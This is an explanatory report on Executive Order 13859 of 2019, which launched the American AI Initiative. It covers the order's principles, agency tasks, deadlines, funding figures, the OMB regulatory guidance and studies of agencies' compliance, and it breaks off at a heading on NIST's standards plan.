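# Executive Order 13859: what the 2019 order launching the American AI Initiative said

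## The order's background, five principles and six objectives

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on February 11, 2019. It launched the American AI Initiative, a coordinated strategy for the US federal government's work on artificial intelligence (AI). The order has ten sections. The first two contain five principles and six objectives, and most of the rest assign tasks to research agencies, regulators and White House offices, on subjects including research budgets, government data, technical standards and job training. The official text, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), fills six pages of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal.

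An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can use one to tell agencies what to prioritize, whom to consult and when to report. A JD Supra legal commentary on a later AI order explains that an executive order "does not itself create law" and mainly directs federal agencies. An order also cannot appropriate money, since the Constitution leaves that to Congress, and a later president can cancel it at will. Orders still matter while they are in force. Foley's *What the New Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity Means* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points to their effect on agencies' priorities, particularly in procurement and enforcement.

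### The offices involved and the years before 2019

A few offices carry out most of the order. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the president's budget and oversees the rules that agencies write. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976, advises the president on science and coordinates federal research programs. Both are part of the White House. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, is the government's measurement and standards institute.

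The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a group of officials from several agencies, coordinates the initiative. The White House set it up in May 2018 under the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body that dates from 1993. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Government Accountability Office survey of federal AI duties, the OSTP director now co-chairs the committee with a representative of the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, who changes every year.

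Federal AI policy began about three years before Trump signed the order. In May 2016, under President Barack Obama, the National Science and Technology Council formed a subcommittee on machine learning and AI. That October, the White House published a general report on the future of AI and a national strategic plan for AI research and development (R&D). The plan's seven strategies included long-term research investment, shared public datasets, standards and benchmarks, and a better understanding of the research workforce. The 2019 order also covered these four subjects. In December 2016, the White House published another report, on automation and the economy.

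Canada announced a national AI strategy in March 2017. China followed in July 2017 with a plan to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, and France published its own strategy in March 2018. By early 2019, many in Washington complained that the United States, unlike its competitors, had no national strategy. The United States did have the 2016 research plan, which nobody had withdrawn, but that plan covered research and did not commit the Trump administration to anything on regulation, trade or the protection of American technology.

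### The five principles

Section 1 says the United States "is the world leader" in AI R&D and deployment, so the stated policy is to "sustain and enhance" that lead. It describes continued leadership as "of paramount importance" to the economy and national security, in a sentence that also opens the White House announcement, *Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Five principles guide the Initiative. Each begins "The United States must", which commits the country as a whole, and none names an official responsible for acting on it.

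(a) *Breakthroughs.* The country must "drive technological breakthroughs in AI" in government, industry and universities to promote scientific discovery, economic competitiveness and national security.

(b) *Standards and barriers.* The country must drive the development of "appropriate technical standards". These are agreed specifications and test methods, and private or international bodies write most of them. The country must also reduce barriers to "the safe testing and deployment of AI technologies", so that new industries can form and existing ones can adopt AI.

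(c) *Workers.* Current and future generations of American workers need the skills "to develop and apply AI technologies". The phrase covers both the people who build AI and the much larger number who will use it at work.

(d) *Public trust.* The country must "foster public trust and confidence" in AI and, wherever the technology is used, protect privacy, civil liberties and "American values", which the order does not define. The stated purpose is "to fully realize the potential of AI technologies for the American people." This wording suggests that trust and civil liberties matter at least partly because people who distrust AI will not use it.

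(e) *International policy.* The United States must promote an international environment that supports American research and "opens markets for American AI industries", while protecting its technological advantage and keeping critical AI technologies from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". These aims can conflict, and the order has no rule for choosing between them when a product involves both. It also names no country as a competitor or adversary.

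### The six objectives

Under Section 2, certain agencies "shall pursue six strategic objectives" aimed at "promoting and protecting American advancements in AI".

(a) *Research investment.* Agencies are to promote "sustained investment in AI R&D" with industry, universities, and international partners and allies, and to turn the results quickly into capabilities that serve the economy and national security.

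(b) *Data and computing.* Agencies are to widen access to "high-quality and fully traceable Federal data, models, and computing resources". The government holds large collections of weather, health, satellite and economic data, which researchers can use to train and test AI systems. Access must comply with existing law on safety, security, privacy and confidentiality.

(c) *Barriers to use.* Agencies are to "reduce barriers to the use of AI technologies" while protecting civil liberties, privacy and other listed interests. The wording differs slightly from the matching principle, which concerns barriers to *safe* testing and deployment. The objective omits the word "safe" and does not list safety by name among the protected interests.

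(d) *Technical standards.* Standards should minimize vulnerability to "malicious actors" and reflect the government's priorities of innovation and public trust and confidence in AI systems. Agencies are also to develop international standards that promote those priorities. Much of that work depends on persuasion, because federal agencies do not control the bodies that write most standards.

(e) *Training.* Agencies are to train new American AI researchers and users through apprenticeships, skills programs, and scientific and technical education, especially in computer science. Federal employees are among the workers who should benefit.

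(f) *Protection.* Agencies are to develop and carry out an action plan to protect the American advantage in AI "against strategic competitors and foreign adversaries". The details depend on a separate National Security Presidential Memorandum, a presidential directive on security matters that Trump issued the same day.

### How the two lists fit together

The two lists overlap without matching one to one.

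| Principle (Section 1) | Objectives that take it up (Section 2) |
|---|---|
| (a) Breakthroughs | (a) research investment; (b) data and computing |
| (b) Standards and fewer barriers | (c) barriers to use; (d) technical standards |
| (c) Skilled workers | (e) training |
| (d) Public trust and civil liberties | None of its own; conditions inside (b), (c) and (d) |
| (e) International environment: research support | Partly (a), through work with partners and allies |
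| (e) International environment: open markets | None |
| (e) International environment: protection of technology | (f) protection |

The six objectives cover public trust less than the other four principles. Each of those four has at least one objective that advances part of it, whereas trust appears only as a condition on other goals. Agencies must open their data while maintaining privacy, and reduce barriers while protecting civil liberties. The objective on standards comes closest to a positive duty, since standards should reflect the priority of public trust. An agency could therefore report progress on all six objectives without having a program mainly intended to earn the public's confidence or to check whether AI had harmed anyone's rights. The principle still has some practical effect through the order's tasks on regulation and standards. OMB must publish a draft of its guidance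 on regulation for comment "to help ensure public trust", and NIST's standards plan concerns "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems".

Opening foreign markets gets even less attention, with neither an objective nor a task. The nearest provisions cover research collaboration with foreign partners and American leadership in standards bodies. Both might help exporters in the long run, since a company can sell more easily abroad when foreign buyers use standards it helped to write. But the order did not require any official to negotiate access, finance a sale or even report on obstacles to trade. Trump assigned work of this kind six years later in Executive Order 14320 of July 23, 2025, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code. That order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to establish an American AI Exports Program and made the Secretary of State responsible for analyzing "market access",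 including technical barriers to trade.

By contrast, data and computing have their own objective and a long section of tasks, but no principle mentions them. They fit under the principle about breakthroughs only because researchers need both.

### Who has to act

Under Section 3, the Select Committee coordinates the Initiative, and its co-chairs decide which agencies carry it out. These "implementing agencies" are those that conduct foundational AI research, develop and deploy AI applications, provide educational grants, or regulate AI and issue guidance on it. The order does not list them, which made the arrangement flexible but also meant that readers could not tell from the text alone whether a given department had to pursue the six objectives.

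Later sections divide the implementing agencies by function. Those that perform or fund research ("AI R&D agencies") have budget duties, those that regulate must review their regulatory powers, and those that give educational grants must consider AI in their fellowship programs. Some tasks extend beyond the implementing agencies, such as the review of federal data and models, which the order assigns to "heads of all agencies". GAO describes the duty to budget for AI research as applying to the heads of implementing agencies generally, but the order limits it to those that also perform or fund R&D.

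The order's wording makes some duties firmer than others. The OMB director "shall issue" a memorandum and "shall publish" a notice, and the Select Committee "shall submit" a report, so anyone can check later whether these documents exist. Research agencies have looser duties. They "shall consider AI as an agency R&D priority" and "shall explore opportunities for collaboration", and an agency head who thought briefly about either and changed nothing could fairly claim to have complied. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "to the extent appropriate and consistent with applicable law" also soften many of the duties.

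A few provisions require less than they appear to. Research agencies "shall budget an amount for AI R&D" that is "appropriate for this ...", but the order sets no figure or minimum. Within 180 days, agencies "shall consider methods" of improving the data that researchers most want, but the deadline does not apply to making the improvements.

Section 9 of the order defines artificial intelligence as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", including research, prototypes, applications, supporting systems, datasets and standards. This definition is circular, and it describes a category of spending instead of a technology. It may be adequate for counting research money, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether a particular piece of software is AI. Congress later adopted a more usable definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which describes AI as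 a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives.

### The calendar

The order sets time limits for eleven tasks. Nine run from the date of signing, one from the yearly appropriations, and one from the publication of OMB's memorandum.

| Due | Task |
|---|---|
| May 12, 2019 (90 days) | OMB invites public requests for federal data and models |
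| May 12, 2019 | OMB investigates barriers to the use of those data and models |
| May 12, 2019 | The Select Committee makes recommendations on AI education and the workforce |
| June 11, 2019 (120 days) | OMB updates its guidance on inventories of data and source code |
| June 11, 2019 | The president receives the plan to protect the American advantage in AI |
| August 10, 2019 (180 days) | Agencies consider improvements to priority data |
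| August 10, 2019 | The Select Committee reports on cloud computing for research |
| August 10, 2019 | OMB issues its memorandum on the regulation of AI |
| August 10, 2019 | NIST issues a plan for federal work on technical standards |
| 90 days after appropriations, every year | AI R&D agencies identify their AI programs and estimate the spending |
| 180 days after the OMB memorandum | Regulators submit plans for consistency with it |

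OMB is responsible for four of the nine tasks due in 2019, a heavy load for an office whose main business is the budget. Research funding comes first among both the principles and the objectives but has no 2019 deadline. Its only task with a time limit recurs annually and starts only after Congress has acted. The regulators' deadline was also open-ended in practice, because their 180 days could not begin until OMB finished its memorandum, so a delay at OMB would delay every agency waiting for it.

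### Money and enforcement

Section 10 requires agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations". An agency with no money for a task may therefore leave it undone, and the president cannot use the order to move funds that Congress has assigned elsewhere. According to an article in the National Law Review, a senior administration official told the Associated Press at the time that the plan had no funding details and that Congress would have to appropriate the money. *What's in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), published by the policy institute American Action Forum the day after the signing, called the order an important first step but listed the levels of research and education funding among the big questions still unsettled.

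The order also creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity by any party against the United States". If OMB missed its August deadline, a company waiting for regulatory guidance could not sue under the order to get it, nor could a civil liberties group that was unhappy with the guidance sue to challenge it. Another clause preserves agencies' existing statutory powers, so the order could not override a regulator's legal duties.

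These clauses in Executive Order 13859 appear in nearly the same form in Trump's AI orders of 2025, and they shouldn't be read as a sign that the White House was half-hearted in 2019. Under them, compliance depends on pressure from the president, Congress and auditors. The president can press his own appointees, and Congress can ask questions or withhold funds. Auditors can publicize a failure but cannot compel anyone to correct it. In December 2023 GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on carrying out federal AI requirements from various laws and orders. By July 2025 three agencies had implemented four of them.

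### Is the order still in force?

The order is very probably still in force. In September 2025 GAO stated that it "remains in effect" and listed thirteen of its duties among 94 current AI requirements with government-wide reach. The thirteen are continuing duties, such as pursuing the six objectives, prioritizing AI research and reporting plans each year. None comes from the sections on regulation and standards or on protection from rivals. One requires the Select Committee to give technical expertise to the National Council for the American Worker, which, according to OSTP, no longer exists. GAO kept that entry because nobody had revoked the order behind it.

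Later orders do not appear to have revoked the 2019 order. Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), targets state AI laws and does not mention it. Trump signed another AI order, on innovation and security, on June 2, 2026. In July 2026 the policy database AGORA, in its entry *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence (EO 13859)*, still listed the 2019 order as enacted, with no sign of revocation. By contrast, AGORA labels President Joe Biden's main AI order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, "now defunct", because Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. A database label is weaker evidence than the text of a revocation, but a revocation would have been easy to notice.

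The most recent change came on September 29, 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the change applies to future documents and does not immediately alter earlier presidential actions. The 2019 order therefore keeps its title and wording.

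Revoking the order would undo less now than in 2019, because the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 put several of the same functions into law, and a president cannot repeal a law without Congress. Those functions include an interagency committee that the OSTP director co-chairs, a strategic plan that the committee must update at least every three years, and standards work at NIST.

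In January 2025 the second Trump administration described the order as the first executive order on AI. That fits the history, since the Obama administration's 2016 AI documents were reports and plans.

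## Tasks on research money, data, computing and training

Sections 4, 5 and 7 of the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) assign the work on research funding, federal data, computing power and training. Seven of their tasks have deadlines. Two led to dated public documents, a notice about federal data that came two months late and a report on cloud computing that came fifteen months late. A third, the yearly count of AI spending, has produced public figures since September 2019. For the other four, there is little or no evidence that anyone met the deadline.

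Much of what is known about the results comes from OSTP's *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), the White House's report on the order's first year. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *White House Releases American AI Initiative* (2020) dates its release to February 26, 2020, and the National Archives preserves a White House page that lists the report. OSTP wrote the report to show progress, so any required document it leaves out probably did not exist yet.

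### The yearly research cycle

Section 4 of the order adds four steps for AI to the regular federal budget process. The federal fiscal year begins on October 1 and is named for the year in which it ends. The president sends Congress a budget request months before the fiscal year begins, and Congress then decides how much each agency gets. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, can serve as an example of how the four steps work.

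1. While preparing its budget, NSF treats AI as a research priority, "as appropriate" to its mission.
2. It budgets an amount "appropriate for this prioritization". For fiscal 2020 NSF requested $487.6 million, half the total for all civilian agencies.
3. After the president's request goes to Congress, NSF sends its plans to the directors of OMB and OSTP. They travel through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program (NITRD), which Congress set up in 1991 to coordinate federal computing research.
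4. Within 90 days of receiving its appropriation, NSF lists the programs to which the priority applies and estimates the spending on each. Congress enacted the fiscal 2020 appropriation on December 20, 2019, so the list was due by March 19, 2020.

The White House requested over $850 million for AI at NSF for fiscal 2021. The agency also has a say in how the Initiative runs because its director co-chairs the Select Committee, according to NSF budget documents.

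These steps direct NSF to favor AI within whatever funding Congress provides and to report the result, but they don't give it any money. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2020 Budget* (2019) contains the first round of figures. NSF's total request for computing research fell by $90.4 million from the year before. Its request for core AI research rose by $5.7 million, while its requests for all ten other categories fell.

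NSTC reports that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave AI a higher priority, but the agency's request for core AI research fell by about 14 percent, roughly the same as the cut proposed for NIH overall. Across all the agencies that reported figures, requests for core AI research rose by only 1.6 percent.

The fiscal 2020 request is a weak test of the order, because Trump signed the order only a month before the White House sent the request to Congress. The fiscal 2021 request is a better test. It included $1.503 billion for civilian AI research, 54 percent more than the previous year's request. But requests do not determine spending, and Federal News Network's *Trump budget projects doubling federal AI research spending by FY 2022* describes them as "largely symbolic". After Congress acted on the fiscal 2020 budget, agencies expected to spend $1.118 billion on civilian AI research,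 15 percent more than the president had requested.

The order does not require agencies to publish the lists they send to OMB and OSTP. The public sees totals in a yearly budget supplement, which NITRD had to prepare for Congress even before the order. NSTC's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2021 Budget* (2020), the second supplement to include AI figures, is dated August 14, almost five months after the agencies' lists were due.

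### What counts as AI spending

Anyone adding up AI spending has to decide what to include. Section 9 is little help because it defines AI circularly, as federal investments in AI.

The definition is also very broad, covering research on core techniques as well as applications, datasets and "architectural and systems support". The order does not explain how to count a supercomputer that runs AI programs for part of the week, or a weather study in which machine learning is one step among many. It also does not separate AI research from buying and using AI products.

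NITRD had to work out its own rules for counting AI research spending. It created a budget category for AI, defined as research that helps computers perform "tasks that have traditionally required human intelligence". The category covers projects mainly about AI. AI work within a robotics or cybersecurity project stays in that project's category, and agencies report the AI portion separately. For fiscal 2020, the AI category came to $654.4 million and AI work in other categories to $319.1 million, for a total of $973.5 million.

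Agencies seem to have applied these rules very differently. NSF requested $43.8 million for "intelligent robotics and autonomous systems" and counted all of it as AI. NIH requested $241.9 million in the same category and counted none of it, and NASA did the same with its $53.5 million. NIH's robotics projects may have involved less AI than NSF's, but it is hard to believe they involved none. If NIH had counted its full request, as NSF did, the $973.5 million total would have been about a quarter larger.

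### Federal AI spending before and after the order

The Obama White House's 2016 report on the future of AI put unclassified federal spending on AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015, but when Trump signed the order, the government had never published a breakdown by agency. In *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That's Short on Details, Funding*, an article for the news service Bloomberg Government, the market analyst Chris Cornillie gave two newer, partial figures: the Pentagon's fiscal 2019 request and a count of government contracts. The official totals published later measure something different from any of these figures.

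| Amount | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| About $592 million, fiscal 2018 | Unclassified AI contracts across the government | Classified contracts and, normally, research grants |
| About $1.9 billion, fiscal 2019 | The Pentagon's request for AI-related research, development and testing | Civilian agencies |
| $973.5 million, fiscal 2020 | The first total under the order: requests for civilian AI research | The Pentagon |
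| $1.118 billion, fiscal 2020 | The same research, estimated after Congress had acted | The Pentagon |
| $1.503 billion, fiscal 2021 | Requests for civilian AI research | The Pentagon |

The first total under the order is about half the Pentagon's $1.9 billion and two-thirds more than the $592 million in contracts, but neither difference therefore shows a change in AI spending. NSTC warns that its total is "not comparable to any prior-year reports". According to NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*, the fiscal 2021 figures can only be compared with NITRD's own.

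Military spending is the largest gap in the public figures. The fiscal 2020 supplement records that the Defense Department "reported no investments for AI", which means only that the figures were not public. Federal Budget IQ (2019) reported that US Chief Technology Officer Michael Kratsios, in a speech on September 10, 2019, put defense investment in AI at nearly $1 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget* counted about $4 billion in the Pentagon's fiscal 2020 request, and a different search of the budget documents returned more than $7.9 billion. The estimates differ mostly because they use different definitions of AI.

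The White House promised to double civilian AI research spending by fiscal 2022. AIwire (2020) noted that the baseline was the $973.5 million the president had requested for fiscal 2020, not the larger sum agencies expected to spend. That put the target at about $1.95 billion instead of $2.24 billion.

More recent totals are much higher. NITRD reports $3.12 billion spent in fiscal 2023, $2.98 billion enacted for fiscal 2024 and $3.32 billion requested for fiscal 2025. It says this reporting began in response to the order, which is good evidence that the order changed how the government tracks AI research. The evidence that the order caused the growth is much weaker, since Congress had passed its own AI law by then and interest in AI had soared. The figures may also cover more than they used to. NITRD still calls them "nondefense", but its list of contributing agencies for fiscal 2025 includes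 several Defense Department offices.

### Federal data

Section 5 requires every agency to review its data and models for ways to give outside AI researchers more access. The order does not specify whether "models" means trained AI systems, scientific simulations or both. Agencies must also improve their inventories of data and models, and prioritize improvements based on researchers' feedback.

OMB had to publish a notice by May 12, 2019, to collect that feedback, and it published *Identifying Priority Access or Quality Improvements for Federal Data and Models* (2019) in the Federal Register on July 10. According to Federal Times' *Government wants to know how to make data better for AI* (2019), OMB asked the public ten questions, including which datasets are most useful, which agencies hold them and how to improve their quality. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington policy group,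 welcomed the effort in *Comments to OMB on Federal Data and Models for AI R&D* (2019) and urged OMB to make user demand a permanent part of how the government decides what to release.

The delay disrupted the next step. Agencies were supposed to consider by August 10 how to improve the "priority data identified by the AI research community", and what that would cost. The Center for Data Innovation filed its comments on August 9. Agencies could hardly have studied such comments in a day, so any agency that met the deadline must have relied on other advice. The Energy Department had already sought some. *Data and Models*, a report by researchers from six national laboratories, describes a one-day meeting that the department's Office of Science held on June 5 about access to research data, models and computing.

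OSTP wrote in February 2020 that "many efforts" to release more data were under way. The one example it gave was that NSF and the Federal Highway Administration were studying privacy techniques that would let researchers use a highway research dataset remotely.

OMB and the Select Committee also had until May 12 to investigate what was keeping researchers from using federal data. The first-year report lists obstacles such as poor formats, hard-to-find data, unclear origins and intellectual property. It gives no completion date for the investigation and cites no separate study.

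Under a third data task, OMB had until June 11, 2019, to update its guidance on agencies' inventories of data and source code. The first-year report does not mention this update. It instead cites the Federal Data Strategy, a general framework for managing government data, and its 2020 action plan. OMB may have issued the guidance without much notice, but it would be strange for a report on the order's achievements to omit it.

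Before opening more data, agencies must work with their senior privacy officials and the heads of federal statistical offices to check for privacy and security problems. These include problems caused by the "association or compilation" of data. Two harmless datasets can become sensitive when combined, for example when someone matches a list of hospital visits without names to a public record of ages and postcodes. For sensitive data, the order asks agencies to explore "appropriate controls on access", which could allow some access without full publication.

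### Supercomputers and the cloud

The Departments of Defense, Commerce, Energy, and Health and Human Services, along with NASA and NSF, must give AI priority on their high-performance computers "to the extent appropriate." Time on these machines is scarce, and managers often keep some of it to assign at their own discretion. The order directs the agencies to give AI more of this discretionary time and of any reserves. It provides no new computers, so, much as with the funding priority, more time for AI means less for other projects.

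This task has no deadline. OSTP cites as an example of progress a partnership in which the Energy Department opened its largest supercomputers to cancer research that uses AI, but it does not say how many computing hours went to AI before or after the order.

The order sets a firmer task on cloud computing, in which researchers rent computing power from a company over the internet. The Select Committee, "in coordination with" the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing and property agency, had to report to the White House on it by August 10, 2019. Cornillie wrote instead that GSA had to make the report.

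The committee's report, the NSTC's *Recommendations for Leveraging Cloud Computing Resources for Federally Funded Artificial Intelligence Research*, is dated November 17, 2020, two weeks after Trump lost the presidential election. Two of its eight writers worked at GSA. It recommends more agency trial projects with commercial clouds, better training for researchers, a single login for several services, and software that can run on different companies' clouds without being rewritten. At least seven agencies had already started such projects. The other three recommendations each called for a task force within 90 days, by February 15, 2021, which left the work to the Biden administration.

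Officials under Biden returned to the subject in *Lessons Learned from Federal Use of Cloud Computing To Support Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2022 NITRD report on what agencies had learned from their cloud projects. Its summary presents this as progress on the order's supercomputer priority, which suggests that officials had begun to treat the two tasks as one.

### Fellowships and advice on education

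Section 7 requires agencies that give educational grants to consider AI a priority within "existing Federal fellowship and service programs", so again the order redirects money instead of adding any. The programs range from high school to the early careers of university faculty. They include scholarships for service, which students repay by working for the government, and direct commissioning, through which specialists join the armed forces as officers. They also include programs that use AI to adapt courses to each student.

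These programs must give preference to American citizens "to the extent permitted by law", so the order cannot override eligibility rules that Congress has written for a program. The order does not say how strong the preference should be.

Agencies report their plans to the Select Committee's co-chairs every year but don't have to publish them. OSTP lists programs at eight agencies that were supporting people in AI, including sixteen programs at NSF. Many are general programs, such as NSF's graduate fellowships and a marine policy fellowship at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The list doesn't give the number of AI awards in each year, so it can't show whether the order shifted any fellowships toward AI. Meanwhile, in the first budget request after the order, NSF's funding for education and workforce projects in computing fell by 26 percent, from $81.3 million to $60.2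 million.

The order also required the Select Committee to give recommendations on AI education to the government's committee on science and technology education by May 12, 2019. The first-year report doesn't mention any such recommendations. It refers readers to a five-year education strategy from December 2018, two months before the order, and says the Select Committee was advising a different body, the National Council for the American Worker.

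### The duties that remained in 2025

Of the thirteen duties from the order that GAO still considered current in July 2025, twelve come from these three sections:

- Five concern research: treating AI as a priority, budgeting for it, sending plans, listing programs and their cost, and looking for outside partners.
- Four concern data and computing: reviewing data and models, identifying barriers to their use, finding better ways to share them, and giving AI priority on supercomputers.
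- Three concern training: the priority in fellowships, the yearly plans for it, and the advice to the National Council for the American Worker.

GAO listed only duties with work still to come, so it left out the one-time tasks of 2019, such as the inventory guidance and the education recommendations, whether or not anyone had completed them. The list also does not show that agencies are doing the work, since GAO set out to describe the requirements and did not test compliance with each one.

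The Select Committee had a duty to advise the council, which no longer exists, and in early 2020 the committee was contributing to the council's planned workforce strategy.

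## Tasks on regulation, technical standards and protection from rivals

Section 6 of the order covers AI that companies build and sell. It calls for guidance to regulators and a plan for technical standards. NIST delivered the standards plan a day early. OMB finished the guidance fifteen months late, and most agencies then published no plan for following it. Section 8 is meant to keep American AI from rival countries. The plan it calls for to protect the American advantage does not appear to be public.

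### From OMB to the regulators

Section 6(a), as printed in the Federal Register, gave the OMB director 180 days to issue a memorandum to the heads of all agencies, in coordination with OSTP and the White House councils on domestic and economic policy. The memorandum had to inform agencies' regulatory and other approaches to industries that use AI, and consider ways to reduce barriers to AI's use. Section 6(b) required OMB to publish a draft for public comment before issuing the final version. Once the memorandum was issued, Section 6(c) gave regulators 180 days to review their legal powers over AI and send OMB their plans to "achieve consistency with the memorandum".

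| Step | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OMB publishes a draft for comment | Before the final version | January 13, 2020 |
| OMB issues the final memorandum | August 10, 2019 | November 17, 2020 |
| Regulators send OMB their plans | 180 days after the memorandum | Due May 17, 2021; few agencies published one |

OMB opened the comment period with its *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020), five months after the final memorandum was due. If OMB had met its deadline, the regulators' plans would have been due in early February 2020, but they were instead due almost four months into Joe Biden's presidency. *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition*, a client note written at the time by the law firm Wiley, described the guidance as "relatively light touch" and pointed out that new leaders would be in charge when agencies did the planning.

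These steps place no duties on companies. Section 6 gives tasks to the OMB director, agency heads and the Secretary of Commerce. A company would face a new obligation only if a regulator later wrote a binding rule under powers Congress had already granted. The order doesn't require any regulator to write one, and an agency could satisfy Section 6(c) with a plan that proposes no regulation.

### What OMB told regulators

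OMB director Russell Vought signed the final memorandum, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), usually cited as M-21-06. It covers AI developed and used outside the federal government, not agencies' own use of it. Vought addressed it to independent regulatory agencies as well as the cabinet departments.

He took his definition of AI from the defense authorization act of August 2018 instead of using the order's circular one. The act's definition includes systems that can "learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to data sets". It had been law for six months when Trump signed the order, so the order's drafters could have used it too.

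The memorandum lists ten principles for agencies to consider: public trust, public participation, scientific integrity, risk assessment, benefits and costs, flexibility, fairness, disclosure, safety and security, and coordination between agencies. Vought combined them with a general preference for restraint. Agencies "must avoid" actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth" and must not hold AI to "an impossibly high standard".

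Suppose a regulator is considering a rule on software that looks for tumors in X-rays. Under M-21-06, the regulator would first identify a specific problem and ask whether existing rules, including state and local ones, already deal with it. It would then compare the software's mistakes with those doctors make without it. If the software lowers the overall risk, the regulations "presumably should permit" it. If a serious problem remains, the regulator would estimate the costs and benefits of several responses, in dollars where possible.

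Some of those responses involve no new regulation. An agency can publish guidance for an industry, run a pilot program that exempts certain AI products from existing rules, rely on private technical standards, promote a voluntary framework, or decide to do nothing.

Alongside its case against regulation, the memorandum warns in a technical appendix that an AI system may pursue its goals in ways that people never intended, and so harm privacy, civil rights or safety. For high-risk uses, agencies should consider whether backup systems are necessary, how to limit what the AI can do when it fails, and how to detect the failure. Vought also accepted that AI can produce discriminatory decisions, but agencies only "should consider" those effects, which is weaker than the "must" attached to innovation.

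*New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, a Brookings Institution commentary, called the guidance "reasoned" and its scope reasonable, but found "real causes for concern" about its long-term effect on AI regulation. The difference in wording gives that criticism some support. The practical effect of that difference is harder to judge, because the memorandum could not override any agency's duties under existing law, including the anti-discrimination statutes.

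Vought also raised the possibility of federal agencies acting against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative State laws" that prevent a national market. The 2019 order does not mention conflicts with state law, but Trump made them the subject of Executive Order 14365 in 2025.

Vought tells agencies to follow OMB's guidance under Section 5 of the order on making federal data and models easier to find and use. This may be the inventory guidance that was due in June 2019 and that OSTP left out of its first-year report. But he gives no title or date for it, so the passage is weak evidence that OMB ever issued the inventory guidance.

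### The plans that agencies published

M-21-06 included a five-part template for the regulators' plans. The order had only required agencies to send the plans to OMB, but M-21-06 also required them to post the plans on their websites, where outsiders could check them.

*Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, published by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) on December 20, 2022, reported that 88 percent of the agencies examined had provided no plan. A later version of the study, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* by Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), reported that 36 of 41 agencies had not published one. The five that had were the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services (HHS), and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the US Agency for International Development.

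The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the most detailed of the five plans. HHS already regulates a good deal of AI because it includes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every part of its template.

| Part of the template | HHS | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes that authorize the agency to regulate AI | 11 | None |
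| Collections of AI-related information | More than 32 | None |
| Priority uses of AI | 12 | None |
| Regulatory barriers to AI | 10 | None |
| Planned regulatory actions | 4 | None |

The difference may come partly from how the two departments read the template. It calls for statutes that authorize regulations "specifically" on AI, and a strict reader could find very few of those in 2021. HHS also counted statutes that authorized such regulations indirectly. A strict reading explains less of the difference in the other rows, which cover uses, barriers and plans. Lawrence and colleagues doubt that all five agencies made a serious attempt to identify their powers. They attribute the quality of the HHS plan to work the department was already doing, including a department-wide AI strategy and an FDA action plan for medical devices that use AI. The order may therefore have led HHS to gather and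 publish this work without having prompted much of it.

The Department of Transportation published no plan, which is more surprising than Energy's empty one because Transportation includes the agencies that regulate aviation and set safety standards for cars. The Departments of Commerce, Homeland Security, and Housing and Urban Development also published no plans.

The 88 percent figure depends on the researchers' estimate of which agencies had to write regulatory plans, because the 2019 order left that choice to the Select Committee's co-chairs. The researchers asked a committee member for the list and got no answer. They settled on 41 agencies, made up of the cabinet-level departments and agencies, 19 independent regulators and the Agency for International Development, but some of these may never have had to write a plan. The full study covered more than 200 agencies, but most of that search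 concerned a separate duty, under a 2020 executive order, to publish inventories of the government's own AI uses.

The researchers could also see only what was public. For each agency, they tried the web address OMB had prescribed, searched the web and the agency's own site, and checked the government's AI publications library. An agency that sent its plan to OMB but never posted it would have complied with the order and broken only the memorandum's posting rule. So the study is good evidence that agencies failed to publish plans, but weaker evidence that they failed to write them.

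The study's other headline figure is that outsiders could verify fewer than 40 percent of all requirements as implemented. This figure covers 45 requirements from the 2019 order, the 2020 order and the AI in Government Act of 2020, so it doesn't measure implementation of Executive Order 13859 alone. The researchers could verify about 27 percent as implemented, classed 16 percent as not implemented and could not determine the status of the remaining 58 percent.

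The 2019 order did better than the other two measures. The researchers confirmed that 39 percent of its requirements had been implemented, found that 4 percent had not, and could not determine the status of the other 57 percent. (The summary table in the 2023 paper swaps the headings "implemented" and "not implemented", as its text makes clear.) Agencies may have met some of the unverified requirements, since many of the order's duties, such as considering AI a priority or exploring collaboration, need not produce any document that an outsider could find.

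Lawrence and colleagues blame the poor results on a shortage of experts, staff and committed leaders, and on vague instructions about who had to comply. The late deadline probably made these problems worse for the regulatory plans, since Biden's appointees inherited a task they had not designed.

### NIST's plan for technical standards

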